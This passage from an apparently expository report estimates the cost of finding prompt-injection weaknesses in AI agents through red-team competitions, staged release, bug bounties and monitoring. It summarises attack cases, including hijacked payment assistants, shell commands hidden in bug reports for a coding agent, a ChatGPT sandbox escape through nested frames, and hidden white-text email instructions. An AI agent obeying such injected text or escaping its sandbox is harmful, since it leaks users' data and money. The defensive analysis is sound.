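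Prize money is a poor measure of what a competition costs. If each attempt took a participant two minutes, the 272,000 attempts would have taken about 9,070 hours, or roughly 20 hours per person. At the worked example's rate of $100 an hour, this work would cost $907,000, which is more than twenty times the prize pool, or about $105 per success. The two minutes are an assumption, but labour would be the largest cost at any plausible figure.

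Most of that labour is unpaid. In an earlier competition, Gray Swan paid cash prizes to 161 people out of thousands. The ten best also got fast-tracked job interviews, which cost the organisers little. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a security engineer who began by breaking models for fun. He entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. A deployer can't count on hundreds of people testing a little-known invoice assistant for so little pay.

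The prize pool also excludes the cost of hosting, scenario design, grading and model calls. At the five cents an attempt in Netguru's estimate, the model calls alone would have cost $13,600.

Two other competitions show how much the figure depends on the target and the prize. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on the competition for which Gray Swan paid those 161 prizes. Stormrae (2026), a company that runs testing games on a blockchain, invited the public to persuade a single agent to hand over its funds. Stormrae's figures come from a press release.

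| Competition | Prize money | Attempts | Successes | Per attempt | Per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 22 models | $171,800 | 1.8 million | Over 60,000 | 10 cents | Under $2.90 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 13 models | $40,000 | 272,000 | 8,648 | 15 cents | $4.60 |
| Stormrae, one agent | Over $28,000 | 64,526 | 5 | 43 cents | $5,600 |

Participants in Stormrae's game paid for their attempts, and 70% of what they paid went into the prize pool. The $5,600 therefore came largely from the participants, so it is of little use for estimating what a company would have to spend.

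### Counting weaknesses instead of successes

A deployer wants to know how many different weaknesses to repair, and 8,648 successes greatly overstate that number. With 13 models and 41 scenarios, participants could break at most 533 combinations. Even if they had broken all of them, the prize money would come to $75 per combination.

The cost can be estimated more closely for the two models at the extremes. The organisers left four warm-up scenarios out of their final results. Of the other 37, participants broke all with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 with Claude Opus 4.5. At 15 cents an attempt, each broken scenario cost about $79 with Gemini and $138 with Claude. A successful attack cost 17 times as much against Claude as against Gemini, but a broken scenario cost less than twice as much. Most of the extra successes against Gemini were new ways to break scenarios that participants had already broken.

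Several broken scenarios may share one weakness. Dziemian describes one template, a fake control panel for a simulated world, that worked with little change in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Automated attackers also reword one trick thousands of times, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026).

For the email assistant, the number of repairs may be smaller still. If 15 differently worded hostile emails get it to pay an unknown account, the deployer can stop them all by restricting the payment tool to approved payees. A test report should group successful attacks by the missing limit that made them harmful, because listing 15 vulnerabilities would make the test look more productive than it was.

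### Testing until nothing is left

Testing in the arena never reached a point where attacks stopped working. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, and Dziemian reports no sign of a plateau. After 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, the next success still took about as many attempts as the earlier ones had.

The larger competition fits this pattern. It had 6.6 times as many attempts as the arena and about seven times as many successes, so the overall success rate was just over 3% in both. The close match is partly a coincidence because the models and rules differed. Gray Swan reports rates of 1.47% to 6.49% for individual models in the larger competition. Zou and colleagues found that nearly all the agents broke their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 queries.

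Still, the straight line is weaker evidence than it looks, because the organisers counted repeated successes and participants could reuse a working template in other scenarios. A fixed success rate produces a straight line even if every success exploits the same weakness. For some models, the curve became steeper after several thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it. Participants did run out of new scenarios to break for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they had broken all 37.

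So the arena doesn't show that every model has an endless supply of different weaknesses. But it does rule out a plan to test until attacks stop succeeding, because the budget would have run out first, on the strongest model as well as the weakest. A deployer that repairs the weaknesses it finds should see the rate fall, because the easiest ones to find go first. Each remaining weakness then costs more to find.

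### The chance of finding a weakness

A tester can instead decide in advance how rare a weakness she wants to be able to find, then work out how many attempts she needs. The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, gives her chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts, which is about 99% at *p* = 0.5% and *n* = 1,000. For a 95% chance, she needs about 3/*p* attempts, which is 600 at 0.5% and 1,500 at 0.2%.

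Attackers benefit from the same arithmetic, and they usually get far more attempts than testers do. Suppose the email assistant has 5,000 customers and each receives ten hostile emails a year.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in the tester's 1,000 attempts | At least one success in the attackers' 50,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 0.05% | 39% | Almost 100% |
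| 0.01% | 10% | 99% |
| 0.001% | 1% | 39% |

A test of this size reliably finds the weaknesses in the first row. It will probably miss those in the third row, although they will almost certainly harm some customer within the year. To have a 95% chance of finding a weakness that one attempt in 10,000 exposes, the tester would need 30,000 attempts, which would cost about $40,000 at $1.33 each.

The tester can make each attempt more likely to succeed by reading the instructions, watching every tool call and rewriting the email accordingly. An outside attacker may never learn why an email failed. If this access makes each of her attempts ten times as likely to succeed, her chance of finding the weakness in the third row rises from 10% to 63% with no additional runs.

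But real attempts are not independent trials with equal odds of success. The table compares the formula with measured results from the Gray Swan benchmarks, as The Decoder and Schneier on Security report them.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
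| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates each time, probably because the single-attempt rate is an average over easy and hard cases. If nine of ten scenarios are immune and attacks on the tenth succeed 5% of the time, the average rate is 0.5%, but a thousand attempts on an immune scenario will all fail. If the tester spreads the thousand attempts evenly, the weak scenario gets a hundred, and the chance of at least one success there is over 99%.

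The same pattern appears in the arena's own data. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 324 attempts per scenario on average. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, participants should have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke 13. Participants chose which scenarios to work on, so uneven effort may explain part of the gap. This is a reason for deployers to cover many scenarios before adding attempts to any one.

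A low success rate per attempt can therefore go together with many breakable scenarios. Reflection hired Gray Swan to test its Beam model with an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts per scenario. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, individual prompt injections rarely worked, but in most scenarios a persistent search could still find one that did. A buyer who saw only the rate per attempt would underestimate how many scenarios can be broken.

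The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. This is a strong result, but it doesn't rule out weaknesses. If the 129 scenarios are a random sample of the situations such an agent meets, then with 95% confidence at most about 2.3% of those situations, or one in 43, are vulnerable to attackers of the same skill.

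### What more attempts cannot find

When the test environment lacks something an attack depends on, *p* is zero during the test. The formula then gives zero no matter how many attempts the tester pays for.

The arena, for example, gave each participant one injection in a single exchange, so it could not reveal an attack that works through the email assistant's notes in a later session. Longer attacks can also change which model looks safer. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the network and security company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models with single prompts and with longer conversations, and the two methods ranked the models differently.

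Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, tested four complete agent products, including OpenClaw and Claude Code. Their attacker talked with the agent over several turns and also tampered with the results that tools returned. It succeeded in 93.9% of cases on average. This attacker is much more powerful than a stranger who sends an email, because it also controls the user's side of the conversation. The result matters most for agents that take requests from the public, and less for an assistant that only its owner can instruct.

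How realistic the scenarios are can also affect the results. In the arena, attacks on coding agents succeeded in 2.51% of attempts and attacks on other tool-using agents in 4.82%. The organisers had built the coding scenarios from records of real work, and they suspect that these looked more like the material in the models' safety training. If they are right, the artificial scenarios exaggerated the risk. Testing a copy of the email assistant with twelve tidy invented emails in its mailbox could also overstate the risk, or understate it.

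The test also has to use the same safeguards as the launched agent. VentureBeat reports that an automated attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment on 7.03% of single attempts without Anthropic's safeguards and 2.09% with them. A deployer that tests without the safeguards it will use after launch finds more successful attacks for its money, but the safeguards would block some of them.

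Faults in the test program can be worse than any of these differences. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that gave a small Llama model an attack success rate of 62.8%. Much of that figure came from scoring errors and from hostile text that the program never delivered to the model. In a corrected test, the model read the hostile text in 41 of 43 attacks and obeyed it in none. More attempts with the faulty program would only have made the wrong number look more precise. A tester can cheaply catch undelivered text by checking, before the full run, that it appears in the model's input.

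A good simulation can still find weaknesses in the real system. An AI agent from Andon Labs was running a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on a simulated version of the machine. GPT-Red then attacked the live machine and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of a stocked item to 50 cents, listed an expensive new item at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order.

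## What does testing in production cost, and who pays?

Testing in production means looking for weaknesses in an agent while real users rely on it. The deployer can release the agent in stages, attack the live version, pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report, and watch for real attackers. The table estimates the first-year cost of this testing for the maker of the email assistant. The inputs are illustrative and include the earlier assumptions of 5,000 customers, ten hostile emails per customer a year, and income of $5,000 a week.

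| Activity | Cost to the deployer | Who else bears a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation (logs, switches, a way to reverse payments) | $6,000 | New suppliers, who wait longer for their money |
| Staged release to 50 customers for four weeks | $19,800 in postponed income | The 50 customers, who meet the remaining weaknesses first |
| One authorised attack on the live agent | $6,000 | Anyone the test reaches by mistake |
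| Bug bounty for a year | $20,000 | Researchers whose work earns no reward |
| Monitoring for a year | About $23,000 | Customers, who give up some privacy |

The total is about $75,000, nearly five times the $15,500 cost of the test before launch. The bounty and the monitoring make up more than half of the total and recur every year.

### Preparing the live system

In a test environment, an engineer can undo any damage by restoring a saved copy. In production, the deployer needs logs of each email the model read, each tool request and each result. Without them, staff may see that money has left an account but not which email caused the payment.

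Staff also need a switch that turns off the payment tool for every customer and leaves the rest of the assistant running. The switch has to be in the harness, not in the model's instructions.

Reversing an action is harder. Nobody can recall a sent email, but the harness can hold payments to new accounts for 24 hours. This also delays payments to honest new suppliers by a day, and the hold helps only if someone reads the alerts before it ends. The assistant pays invoices on Fridays, so the hold ends on Saturday, when a small firm may have nobody at work. The table includes 60 hours of engineering at $100 an hour for all of this.

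### Releasing to fewer users or with fewer powers

A staged release limits how many people a missed weakness can hurt. It also exposes the agent to material that engineers rarely think to invent, such as genuine notices from suppliers that have changed banks.

Testing in production with fifty customers is less useful for finding attacks, because they receive only about 38 hostile emails in four weeks. If each email has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 17%, and if each has a 0.01% chance, it is 0.4%. Four weeks without a successful attack are therefore weak evidence that the agent is secure.

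The deployer could instead give the assistant to all 5,000 customers but let it only draft replies and payments. About 3,850 hostile emails would then arrive in four weeks. The chance that at least one produces a wrong draft is 32% if 0.01% of hostile emails succeed, and 85% if 0.05% do. If customers pay half price for this version, the deployer gives up $10,000 in income, about half of what it would give up with the small group.

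This arrangement finds more and costs less, but only if someone looks at the drafts. A program could compare each drafted account number with the supplier's earlier ones, if the customers agree.

OpenAI staged the September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra by function. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers received the full cyber functions. This mainly protects third parties whose systems a malicious customer might otherwise attack with the model. It does less against prompt injection, because a trusted tester's agent can also read a web page containing malicious instructions. Testing with a small, vetted group also can't show what malicious users would do with the same functions.

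### Attacking the live agent with permission

An attack on the live agent shows whether the protections around it work together. The mail provider may filter out a hostile email before the assistant reads it, or the bank may stop the payment. A test copy of the agent with a fake mailbox and a dummy bank has neither protection. The live attack also shows how long the deployer's staff take to notice an attack.

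NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that, in six months of assessments, the company's red team found several agents that held individual users' credentials but answered any authorised user on the internal network. The testers could misuse those credentials through the agent, and could often collect them and use them elsewhere. Testers could easily miss this weakness in a test copy with dummy credentials and a single user.

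The team also repeatedly found unrestricted outgoing network traffic, tools that could run arbitrary code, and plain-text passwords that the agent could read. These are all faults in the harness or its surroundings. A deployer can check for most of them before launch, but has to check again in production because the settings may differ there.

To test the live email assistant, a hired tester can open an ordinary customer account and connect her own mailbox. The assistant then pays one dollar at a time into a second bank account she controls. An engineer watches the logs and switches off the payment tool if the test affects anyone else. Twenty hours of the tester's time at $200 an hour and twenty hours of the engineer's at $100 an hour cost $6,000 in total.

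The deployer can permit attacks only on its own system. The bank and the mail provider have not agreed to take part, and their terms may forbid the test. The test may also harm other customers whose accounts share data or tools with the tester's. For example, GPT-Red cancelled a customer's vending-machine order.

### Paying outsiders for weaknesses

A bug bounty attracts people the deployer would not have thought to hire. The deployer pays them only for valid reports, but its staff have to read the invalid ones too. The table is based on 200 reports a year at half an hour each to check, which costs $10,000, and five rewards of $2,000, which add another $10,000.

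OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March, alongside its existing programme for conventional security flaws. It covers attacks in which a third party uses text to hijack a user's agent and make it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. ChatGPT Agent and OpenAI's browser are in scope. Reports of other harmful actions by agents must show plausible and material harm. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own content rules.

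OpenAI's announcement gives no reward amounts, but the news summary *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a maximum of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear recommendations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which closed on 22 June, offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all five of the program's biological safety questions.

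OpenAI's rules for hijacked agents require an attack to work at least 50% of the time. This spares staff from investigating attacks that succeeded by luck, but it excludes some that would be dangerous at scale. An email that hijacks the assistant one time in ten would not qualify under such a rule, yet an attacker who sent it to all 5,000 customers could expect about 500 successes.

The email assistant's deployer could afford to set a lower threshold. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 runs. At 50 cents a run, those 30 runs cost $15 in model calls.

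The researchers carry most of the financial risk. At $100 an hour, a reward of $7,500 pays for 75 hours of work. If only one search in five leads to a reward of that size, a researcher can spend an average of 15 hours on each search before she loses money. An employer may accept the loss because a published discovery advertises its services.

Elad Meged is a founding engineer at Novee Security, which builds AI agents for penetration testing. He submitted several reports about the default setup of Claude Code Action, which lets Anthropic's coding agent respond to proposed changes in a software project. In his attack, an outsider submits a change with shell commands hidden in an ordinary-looking bug report. The agent gets the commands approved, runs them and posts the output, including secrets, where the outsider can read it.

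Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that Anthropic fixed the flaw and paid a bounty in each round, and that Meged found another way through after each fix. He thinks Anthropic was right to pay, but argues that a bounty for each bypass lets a company treat related flaws as separate, closed cases. A deployer could reduce this problem by paying more for an attack that exposes a whole class of weaknesses.

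Competitions can also cover systems that are already in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week public bounty, run by Gray Swan, for indirect prompt injection against production agent harnesses. Reflection and other AI developers are sponsoring it. The report calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, but that is a sponsor's description, and the report gives no results.

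Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists a $300,000 challenge, announced on 20 October 2026, with the "largest-ever prize pool". This is probably the same competition. The prize money is 7.5 times that of the first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Using production harnesses should make the results more useful to deployers, because it can reveal faults in real permissions and approval steps as well as in the model. The results won't show how the email assistant behaves unless its harness is among the targets.

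Sponsors pay for the prizes, but Gray Swan also gains from the participants' work. Forbes BiH reports that the company uses data from its competitions to train the automated attacker it sells, Shade, and its monitoring software, Cygnal.

### The Lockdown Mode bypass, from discovery to repair

A weakness in ChatGPT shows how the costs can fall on different people. Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting for users who handle sensitive data. OpenAI introduced it for enterprise plans and extended it to personal accounts from 4 June 2026, according to its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*.

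The setting is meant to block the last step of an attack, in which the data leaves ChatGPT, but it does not stop hostile text from reaching the model. This protection limits what users can do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) lists live browsing, Deep Research and Agent Mode among the functions that the setting restricts or disables.

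Alexey Bukhteyev of the security company Check Point found a way out of the sandbox in which ChatGPT previews web pages it has written. The sandbox was an isolated area with limited rights, and OpenAI had also blocked the page's ordinary function for opening new windows. But the sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-ups, and a pop-up could run outside the sandbox.

Bukhteyev put a second frame inside the previewed page. The inner frame had its own unblocked function for opening windows, and a window opened from there could send data to an attacker without any of Lockdown Mode's restrictions. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that the attack could start from a malicious prompt, a shared chat or a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that another user has configured).

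The danger depended on the application. Users of the browser version had to open the preview themselves. In ChatGPT Classic, the older desktop application, chatting with the attacker's GPT was enough to send the conversation to the attacker's server, and nothing appeared on the screen. The attacker could also show a fake login page or offer malware disguised as an update, but the user had to click to download the malware.

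On 18 September, after Check Point reported the flaw, OpenAI removed the two sandbox permissions that had made the attack possible, and Check Point's researchers confirmed that their method no longer worked, according to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*. OpenAI made the repair on its servers, so users did not have to install anything. Check Point announced the findings on 5 November, 48 days after the repair, according to the Russian news report *Личные данные пользователей ChatGPT могли утекать даже без их участия*.

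Check Point paid for the search and OpenAI paid for the repair. Users were exposed to the attack until 18 September. Those who had turned on Lockdown Mode had given up functions in exchange for protection, but this attack could bypass it. TechRadar mentions no victims, but any victims would have had little reason to complain because the theft would have left no visible signs.

Testing a full copy of ChatGPT, with the preview window and both applications, would probably have revealed the flaw, so the case doesn't show that production testing was necessary to find it. Testing only the model would have missed it, as would testing in the browser without opening a preview.

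In March, Check Point had also reported a leak in another part of the product. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026) described a hidden connection from the environment where ChatGPT runs code to the public internet. A single malicious prompt could send messages and uploaded files out through it without the user's knowledge.

### Watching for real attackers

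Monitoring can reveal attacks that neither employees nor bounty hunters have tried, and it continues after their testing ends. But it detects an attack only once it has begun, and a customer may have lost money or data by then.

Suppose each customer uses the email assistant once a week, and each run of the target model costs 40 cents. The deployer then pays $104,000 a year for 260,000 runs. Monitoring adds $20,800 if it uses 20% as much computing power as the target model, the share OpenAI estimated for its own system. OpenAI was guarding against much more capable models, so an office assistant may need less monitoring. A short program that checks account numbers would cost almost nothing to run.

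False alarms can cost as much as the computing. If the monitor wrongly flags one run in 1,000, staff have to read 260 false alarms a year. At five minutes each, this costs about $2,200 and brings the total to the $23,000 in the table. If it wrongly flags one run in 100, reading the false alarms costs about $21,700.

Successful attacks may be far rarer. If each of 50,000 hostile emails a year has a 0.01% chance of success, about five will lead to wrong payments. Even if the monitor catches all five, only about one alert in 53 will be real at the lower false-alarm rate. Someone who has dismissed fifty false alerts in a row may also dismiss a real one.

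The customer often can't do this work herself. In 2025, researchers at the security company Radware hid instructions in an email as white text on a white background. When a user asked ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to analyse her mail, it sent personal data from another email to the attackers' server. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data with hidden instructions* explains that the request left directly from OpenAI's cloud, so it bypassed the customer's firewall and left no trace for her to find. Only OpenAI or the mail service could have recorded the theft as it happened.

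Radware reported this weakness on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it about seven weeks later, then publicly acknowledged it on 3 September. That same month, Radware reported a way around the fix, which OpenAI blocked in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026). Users therefore remained exposed for about seven weeks after the first report and about three months after the second.

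These periods run from a researcher's report to a repair, so averaging them wouldn't show how long a real attacker goes unnoticed. Measuring that requires confirmed attacks with a known start. The time may be long, since Anthropic reached two organisations about its models' break-ins and neither had noticed them.

### What a breach costs

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, 12% more than a year earlier. Security teams use IBM's annual report to justify their budgets, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), so a deployer is likely to see this figure when someone proposes more testing.

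The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the study. IBM, which sells security software and services, sponsored it and analysed the results. The average is based on interviews about breaches that 602 organisations in 16 countries suffered between March 2025 and February 2026.

All 602 organisations had already suffered a breach. An expected loss also depends on how likely an attack is to succeed. For the false invoices, a simple estimate is

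*E* = *N* × *p* × *L*,

where *N* is the number of hostile emails a year, *p* the chance that one succeeds, and *L* the average loss from a success. With 50,000 emails, a 0.01% chance and $2,000 per wrong payment, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. If the deployer used IBM's average for *L*, the result would be almost $25 million a year, for a product that earns $260,000.

Breaches also differ in scale. The average breach in India exposed 39,500 records, according to IBM's *India Records Its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach* (2026), while a false invoice may affect a single customer. The average cost of a breach also varies by country. It fell to £3.13 million in the United Kingdom, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), although the global average rose.

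*Methodology Behind Annual Data Breach Cost Report*, a summary of the method used in an earlier edition, indicates that Ponemon left out both very cheap and extremely costly breaches. If it still does, the average excludes the small thefts that an email assistant is most likely to cause and the rare disaster that might bankrupt the assistant's maker.

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) gives an average cost of $6 million for breaches in which attackers used AI, mostly to impersonate people or create malware, whether or not the victim had an agent. More than 20% of organisations reported a breach aimed at AI models or applications, but the announcement gives no separate average cost for these or for hijacked agents.

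The average also doesn't show who loses the money. In its announcement for India, IBM calls its figure a "total organizational cost", so a customer's stolen money presumably counts only if the organisation refunds it. If the email assistant's contract excludes refunds, customers lose the $10,000 and the deployer may record almost no loss. A deployer that compares the cost of monitoring only with its own losses will then spend too little to protect its customers.

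A breach can also cost more than IBM's average. Suppose the assistant's harness stores access keys for all 5,000 mailboxes, and there is a one-in-500 chance each year that an attacker steals them, at a cost of $5 million. This risk adds $10,000 to the expected annual loss, as much as all the false invoices together. The deployer can't estimate the one-in-500 chance from IBM's sample, because it includes only organisations that had a breach.

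## Is a weakness cheaper to find before launch than after?

Firms that sell AI testing generally say that a weakness is much cheaper to find before launch than after. The security company Palo Alto Networks claims in *Red Teaming Your AI Before Attackers Do* (2025) that testing an agent before launch finds problems when they are "exponentially cheaper and easier to fix", but it offers no data. Cabirou, who runs Aona AI, a company that sells such tests, claims in *AI Red Teaming Cost & ROI* (2026) that finding a flaw before launch costs "orders of magnitude" less than containing one afterwards.

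Cabirou supports his claim by comparing the average cost of a test, $30,000 to $50,000, with the average cost of a data breach, $4.88 million, which he takes from IBM's 2024 report. He calls the second figure the cost of an "AI-related" breach, but IBM's average for that year covered breaches of every kind. He also assumes, without giving probabilities, that the agent has a serious weakness, that the test finds it, and that an average breach would otherwise have followed.

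Palo Alto Networks is writing about the cost of the repair, which includes finding the cause, changing the agent and releasing the new version. Cabirou is mostly writing about the harm people suffer before the repair. A late repair can be cheap even when the harm before it was large, so a deployer has to estimate the two separately.

### Where "100 times" comes from

The claim about repairs is much older than AI agents. Synopsys, which sells software security tools, also says that the cost of a fix "increases exponentially" as development goes on, and it cites the Systems Sciences Institute at IBM. The best-known ratios credited to that institute are in Roger Pressman's software engineering textbook: an error that costs one unit to correct during design costs 6.5 units just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release.

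Pressman's source is a set of course notes from 1981. Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book about weakly supported claims in software engineering, searched for the institute and reported in *Rubric* that it was a corporate training programme in Los Angeles. IBM had stopped using the name before 1982. Bossavit found no claim that the institute had collected the data itself. Any project data behind the ratios would be from 1981 or earlier.

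Hillel Wayne goes further in *I ****ing hate Science* (Computer Things, 2021), writing that, as far as anybody knows, the chart is "completely made up". Bossavit's evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that nobody can check the numbers.

Most other versions lead back to Barry Boehm, an American software engineer. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced nearly every citation they found to his *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) or related works. Boehm's book contains a curve of repair costs from large systems at IBM, Bell Labs, the defence contractor TRW and the telephone company GTE. The curve rises about a hundredfold before delivery for large projects and is flatter for small ones. The underlying data points are unpublished, and in two of the four sources it is unclear whether "cost" means working time or money.

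In 2001, Boehm and Victor Basili wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than fixing it during requirements and design. Albin (2016), of Oracle Labs, looked for numbers to support this claim and found none in the copies of the article he could obtain.

Repetition has made the evidence look broader than it is. A 2004 NASA paper lists nine sources for such ratios, and Menzies and colleagues found that only one of them, Boehm's book, rested on real project data. Four of the others were fictitious examples. There are also independent reports of steep increases. For example, workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM gave ratios of 137 and 117 for large projects, but they did not provide the raw data either.

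### Estimates and time records

NIST's *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), a study by the research organisation RTI, includes a table in which the cost of repairing an early error rises from 1 unit to 30 after release. Those figures are invented, and the table is labelled "Example Only". The developers RTI surveyed gave lower figures, shown in the table below.

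| Source | Error made in | Early repair | Late repair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressman's textbook | Design | 1 unit | 60 to 100 units, after release | 60 to 100 |
| NIST, example | Requirements or design | 1 unit | 30 units, after release | 30 |
| NIST, survey on financial software | Requirements | 1.2 hours | 18.7 hours, after release | 16 |
| NIST, survey on engineering software | Coding | 2 hours | 10 hours, after release | 5 |
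| Menzies and colleagues, time records | Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes, in system testing | 1.8 |
| Menzies and colleagues, time records | Coding | 10 minutes | 13 minutes, in system testing | 1.3 |

The survey answers come from very few firms. RTI based the engineering figures on four completed interviews with three vendors and interviewed four developers of financial software. Many firms did not record where errors arose or what they spent on testing.

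At least one of the averages for the financial sector is also wrong. The study gives an average repair time of 17.4 hours, but even the stage with the longest repairs averages only 15.3 hours. Weighting the stages as the study describes gives about 7.9 hours. The 17.4-hour figure appears in the same table as RTI's calculated savings for that sector.

NIST's most prominent result, $59.5 billion a year, is an estimate of what the United States would save if developers found every error in the stage in which they made it. It doesn't compare the cost of finding a weakness before launch with the cost after. RTI extrapolated the figure from two industry groups that make up about 5% of the economy, and NIST calls the national figures approximations. Improvements that the firms considered feasible would save $22.2 billion.

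Menzies and colleagues had far better records. They studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 in which developers logged their working time by the minute. The logs also included the stages in which each error was made and removed. The repair time included recognising the error, preparing the fix and checking it.

The researchers found no consistent increase in fix times for errors found later. They counted a difference only if it passed a 99% confidence test and was not trivially small. Only one did, and it was a threefold increase, far less than a hundredfold one. Errors from the planning stage took a median of 24 minutes to fix when found in the first tests of the code, compared with 8 minutes when found at the earliest review.

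The study's records stop before delivery, so they include no repairs made after launch. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported steep increases even before delivery, which should have appeared in their own data too. This is a good argument against Boehm's curve as a general law, but it doesn't rule out a jump in costs at launch, when real customers and their data become involved.

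The researchers also ignored severity, and about a quarter of the fixes were changes to documentation. Among errors in requirements, the slowest tenth took at least 42 minutes to fix at the first review and at least 126 minutes in system testing. The difference was not statistically significant, but repair times varied so much that the test could have missed a moderate increase. All the projects used the Team Software Process, a disciplined way of working that the employer of two of the researchers developed and promotes.

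Wayne tentatively concludes from the wider literature that some errors, mainly design errors, do cost more to fix when found late. In one analysis he cites, the faults that took six days or more to fix included features that interfered with each other and poor performance across the whole system. He admits that such inferences are largely opinion, and he has a stake in this conclusion because he teaches methods for catching design errors early.

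### Repairing an agent after launch

Neither Palo Alto Networks nor Cabirou cites comparable time records for AI agents. The public cases in the previous section provide dates, which are a poor substitute. OpenAI fixed the email leak about seven weeks after Radware reported it, but that doesn't show how many hours its engineers spent on the repair. A useful comparison would record the working hours for each weakness, its severity, and when testers or users found it.

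For the assistant that reads email and pays invoices, the added cost of a late repair depends on what has to change.

| Weakness | Repair before launch | What launch adds |
|---|---|---|
| The payment tool accepts any account number | Add a list of approved payees to the harness | Fill the list for 5,000 customers and check their past payments |
| The assistant saves false bank details from emails in its notes | Restrict what it may save | Find and remove false details from existing notes |
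| One database holds the keys to every mailbox | Redesign how the assistant connects to mailboxes | Replace the keys and ask customers to reconnect |
| The model follows instructions hidden in emails | Switch models or restrict the tools | Very little, if the tools stay the same |

In the first case, the change to the program may take an engineer an afternoon, whether before or after launch. The harness runs on the deployer's servers, so every customer gets the new version at once. OpenAI repaired the Lockdown Mode bypass this way. The first reports that later repairs cost more date from 1976, when programmers still used punch cards. Menzies and colleagues contrast this with Facebook, which could distribute a new 1.5-gigabyte version every day in 30 minutes.

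The third weakness fits Wayne's conclusion about design. Once thousands of mailboxes depend on the database, the deployer has to keep the old connections working while it builds new ones. Some customers will ignore the request to reconnect and then call support when the assistant stops working.

Retraining a model can be expensive at any stage, but that is a reason to test early only if retraining costs more after launch. The email assistant's deployer rents its model and can't retrain it. The supplier can, and finding the weakness early saves it only the difference in cost. If retraining costs $1 million before launch and $1.05 million after, the early test saves $50,000 in repair costs.

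### The loss before the repair

Repairing the payment tool stops the next theft but doesn't return the money from the last one. A bank can sometimes recover a payment, but nobody can make a contract confidential again once the assistant has sent it to a stranger.

The longer a weakness goes unnoticed after launch, the more customers lose. With the earlier figures of 50,000 hostile emails a year and $2,000 per wrong payment, they lose about $1,900 a week if one hostile email in 1,000 succeeds, or about $19,000 over ten weeks. If one in 200 succeeds, they lose about $96,000 over ten weeks.

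But at the higher rate, about five customers a week lose money, and the deployer should notice well before the tenth week. If the deployer turns off the payment tool after ten complaints, the loss is about $20,000 at either rate. Complaints limit visible losses in this way, but a leaked file usually produces no complaint, so leaks can continue for as long as the weakness exists.

The limit also fails if the attacker is fast. If the attacker sends all customers an email that works one time in ten, the resulting 500 or so wrong payments can cost them $1 million in a night, before the first complaint arrives. If such a campaign has a 5% chance of happening before the deployer finds the weakness, it adds $50,000 to the expected loss.

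### When a test pays for itself

A deployer can combine these costs in a simple rule. A test pays when

*q* × *d* × (*F*₁ + *L* − *F*₀) > *C* + *D*.

Here *q* is the chance that the weakness exists, and *d* is the chance that the test finds it if it exists. *F*₀ is the cost of repairing it before launch, and *F*₁ is the cost of repairing it afterwards. *L* is the expected loss before someone discovers the weakness in use, *C* is the cost of the test, and *D* is the cost of delaying the launch.

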